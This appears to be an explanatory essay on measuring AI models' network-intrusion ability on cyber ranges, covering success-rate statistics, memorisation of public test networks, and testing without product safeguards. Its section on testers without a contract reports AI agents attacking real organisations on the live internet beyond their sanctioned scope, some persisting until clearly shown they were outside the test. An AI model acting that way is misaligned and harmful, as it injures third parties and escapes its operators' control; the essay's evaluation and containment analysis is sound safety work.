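Extra attempts on the same networks reduce only the term that contains *n*. Suppose a model succeeds 90% of the time on half of all company networks and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average success rate is 50%, the variance between networks (τ²) is 0.16, and the variance within each network (σ²) is 0.09. The standard error is 41 percentage points with ten attempts on one network and 40 with a hundred, but it falls to 16 with one attempt on each of ten networks.

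Evaluators can't pick networks at random because few companies would agree to be attacked, so they can only try to build ranges with the features that matter in real networks. Happe and Cito chose Game of Active Directory because they thought simpler test environments left too much out. In a real company, a few wrong passwords can lock an account. Some attacks work only occasionally and may crash the target, which also closes any route through it. Employees' daily activity creates temporary openings for an intruder.

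The researchers acknowledge that their controlled network may differ from real ones, which keep changing, but respond that the network is a standard environment for training new testers. That makes it good for teaching but not representative, since an ordinary company's network may have far fewer weaknesses.

A success on one range proves that the model can take over at least one network of that description. It is also some evidence that the model can take over networks that are worse defended in every respect that mattered to the attack. On that reasoning, Zero Energy's results should worry a firm with similar systems and weaker controls. But difficulty isn't really a single number, though the formula above assumes it is. The first version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones but not Cooling Tower. A firm with poor passwords may also have an odd layout that slows intruders down.

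Two or three ranges can cover more conditions if they differ from one another. According to Ghanem, AISI builds ranges with varied operating systems, layouts and defensive tools, based on the risks that most concern it. If a model succeeds on several dissimilar networks, its success is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one of them.

AISI's own platform is a different kind of network, a cloud system that engineers built for daily work. AISI notes that the attack on it combined several techniques over several steps, much as its ranges require. This is some evidence that the skills carry over, but it comes from only one organisation, and AISI reports no success rate for the attack.

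### A rule for planning, not a forecast

Assumed-breach tests assume that an attacker will eventually reach the local network, as Happe and Cito put it. How likely that is depends on the period considered. A firm with a 5% chance of an intrusion each year has a 64% chance of at least one in 20 years (1 − 0.95²⁰), but in any given year about 19 out of 20 such firms have no intruder.

The rule still makes sense for that firm. If an intrusion would cost it $4 million and better internal defences would halve the damage, those defences save an average of $100,000 a year (0.05 × 0.5 × $4 million). They are worth buying at $60,000 a year, even though the firm will probably not need them this year.

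None of this helps an evaluator estimate how many attacks will succeed. Someone who cites "assume breach" as a reason to ignore the chance that an attacker gets in is treating that chance as 100%, even if it is 5%.

However, model developers can reasonably use the rule as firms do. A developer can ask what its model could do from a foothold, and prepare safeguards for that case, without knowing how often attackers will gain that foothold. It needs the frequency only when it compares the cost of the safeguards with the harm they would prevent.

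### Networks that a model may have studied

Testers are usually unfamiliar with a client's network. But Game of Active Directory comes with a published overview of its machines, users and weaknesses, which a model might have read in training.

Happe and Cito searched their logs for shortcuts based on memorised details and found none. Such a search needs no access to the training data, but it can catch only obvious cases. A model with a vague memory that one server is badly configured might try that server first, and the log would look like the work of a skilled tester.

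Six runs is also a small sample. If a model took a telltale shortcut in one run out of five on average, there would still be about a 26% chance that none of the six runs included it.

The problem has probably grown since that experiment. Happe and Cito published their source code, logs and analysis for other researchers to build on. This material includes passwords that the model recovered, so later models may have trained on a record of successful attacks on the same network. The nine newer models that dos Santos tested each confirmed at least 96% of the network's kinds of weakness, and memory could have contributed to those results. The network's makers keep adding new weaknesses, which helps, but the old ones remain.

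A model can legitimately use some knowledge from its training. In early trials, Happe and Cito found that OpenAI's models already knew enough about penetration testing to need no extra teaching. Human testers also learn from public practice networks, and an evaluator wants to measure what a model has learned that way. The score is misleading only when the model remembers the answers for the particular network in the test.

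A private range such as AISI's largely avoids the problem, but outsiders can't inspect it. Evaluators who want to keep using a public network could make a copy with new names and passwords and with the weaknesses moved to different machines. If a model takes over the original in 60% of runs and the copy in 40%, and the two are equally hard, memory accounts for about 20 percentage points of the original score. Comparing the scores would also detect vague memory that a search of the logs can miss.

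### Testers without a contract

Human testers work under a contract that lists the systems they may attack. Breaking into anyone else's systems could end their careers or lead to criminal charges. A model has no career to lose, and its only equivalent of a contract is the rules of engagement in its instructions.

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In late July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions across ten of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious attempts failed, partly because people outside AISI were careful, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

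Those figures imply that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 were affected. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the two models, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier agent had left online. AISI could not remove that material by resetting its ranges between runs.

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because this had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them behave as intended. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear to have no solution within the agent's limits. But some agents behaved the same way even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

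Other evaluators had similar problems. OpenAI reports that Irregular notified it on 29 July of a separate incident during CTF-style tests of OpenAI's models. Anthropic found four incidents, covering seven runs, in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during CTFs built by an outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. None of the instructions listed the systems Claude was allowed to attack.

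A clear statement of scope would have helped with some models. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was less responsive in a different incident, and stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

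Some newer models show more restraint, but not enough for an evaluator to rely on it. In Anthropic's simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

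AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them:

- **Internet access:** tighter controls, with a specific reason for each decision to allow access.
- **Monitoring:** systems that watch an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside its scope. General security monitoring had caught the July incident only after the agents had acted.
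- **Test design:** limits that assume a model may exceed its instructions, and checks that each task has a solution by the intended route.

By 1 October, AISI had made these changes with support from the NCSC and could resume most of its evaluations. AISI (2026) examined the models' conduct in more detail later that month and stressed that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Technical barriers therefore serve the purpose that a contract serves for human testers, and they work even if the model ignores its instructions.

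Cutting a model off from the internet can make the test less realistic, because criminals have internet access. A model that can't look anything up or download a tool may perform worse than it would in a real attack. But a model is arguably a better stand-in for a criminal than a human tester is, because, like a criminal, it isn't restrained by professional duty or a contract.

The incidents also blur a distinction that evaluators normally draw. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates what a model enables someone to do from whether it behaves as its developers and users intended. Either risk can occur without the other, since a criminal can do harm with a model that follows instructions, and a model that ignores them may be too weak to do much damage. The two risks combine when a capable model does harmful work that its operators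 did not want, as happened in AISI's test. A firm that hires human testers seldom has to investigate both what they can do and whether they will behave as intended.

### Fresh starts and disabled safeguards

An evaluator can rebuild a range after every attempt, which a client can't do with its own network and staff. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, twelve attempts on Zero Energy cost about $2,000. That would pay a human tester for less than two days at $150 an hour.

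Tests of a model are easy to repeat, so evaluators can measure a success rate, which tests by human teams rarely provide. A team that attacked the same network twelve times would remember the route after its first success, so the later attempts would show little about its skill. A model that starts each run with empty notes doesn't remember earlier attempts, so twelve runs are more like single attempts by twelve equally skilled people.

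Repeated runs on a range can give a false picture of how a single attack would go. An exploit that crashes its target nine times out of ten would be useless to a careful intruder, who might get only one try. On a range, the same exploit can fail in nine runs and succeed in the tenth. The completion rate includes those failures, but a report that the model "solved" the range leaves them out.

Evaluators also often test models without the safeguards used in the public product, such as filters that block requests for help with an attack. AISI warns that its Zero Energy results therefore don't reflect performance in public deployment. A public user's chance of getting a complete attack out of the model is roughly the chance of getting past the safeguards multiplied by the model's success rate once past them, and AISI measured only that success rate.

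The difference could be large. Anthropic tested the filters on Claude Fable 5 against its three main incidents and found that they would have blocked all three. But nobody in those incidents was trying to get round the filters, as a determined criminal would.

Developers still have good reasons to test without safeguards. A developer can't decide how strong its safeguards need to be until it knows what the model could do without them. The result also applies directly to anyone who has the unprotected model, including the developer's own staff and anyone who steals a copy. It gives an early indication of what will be possible when models that anyone can download reach the same level, since users can often remove those models' safeguards.

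In a bank's test under TIBER-EU, the testers are not allowed to have the security controls switched off, because the bank wants to know whether they work. The same reasoning applies to a model's safeguards when an evaluator wants to know what the public can obtain from the model. The evaluator would then have to run the range again with the safeguards on and skilled people trying to get past them.
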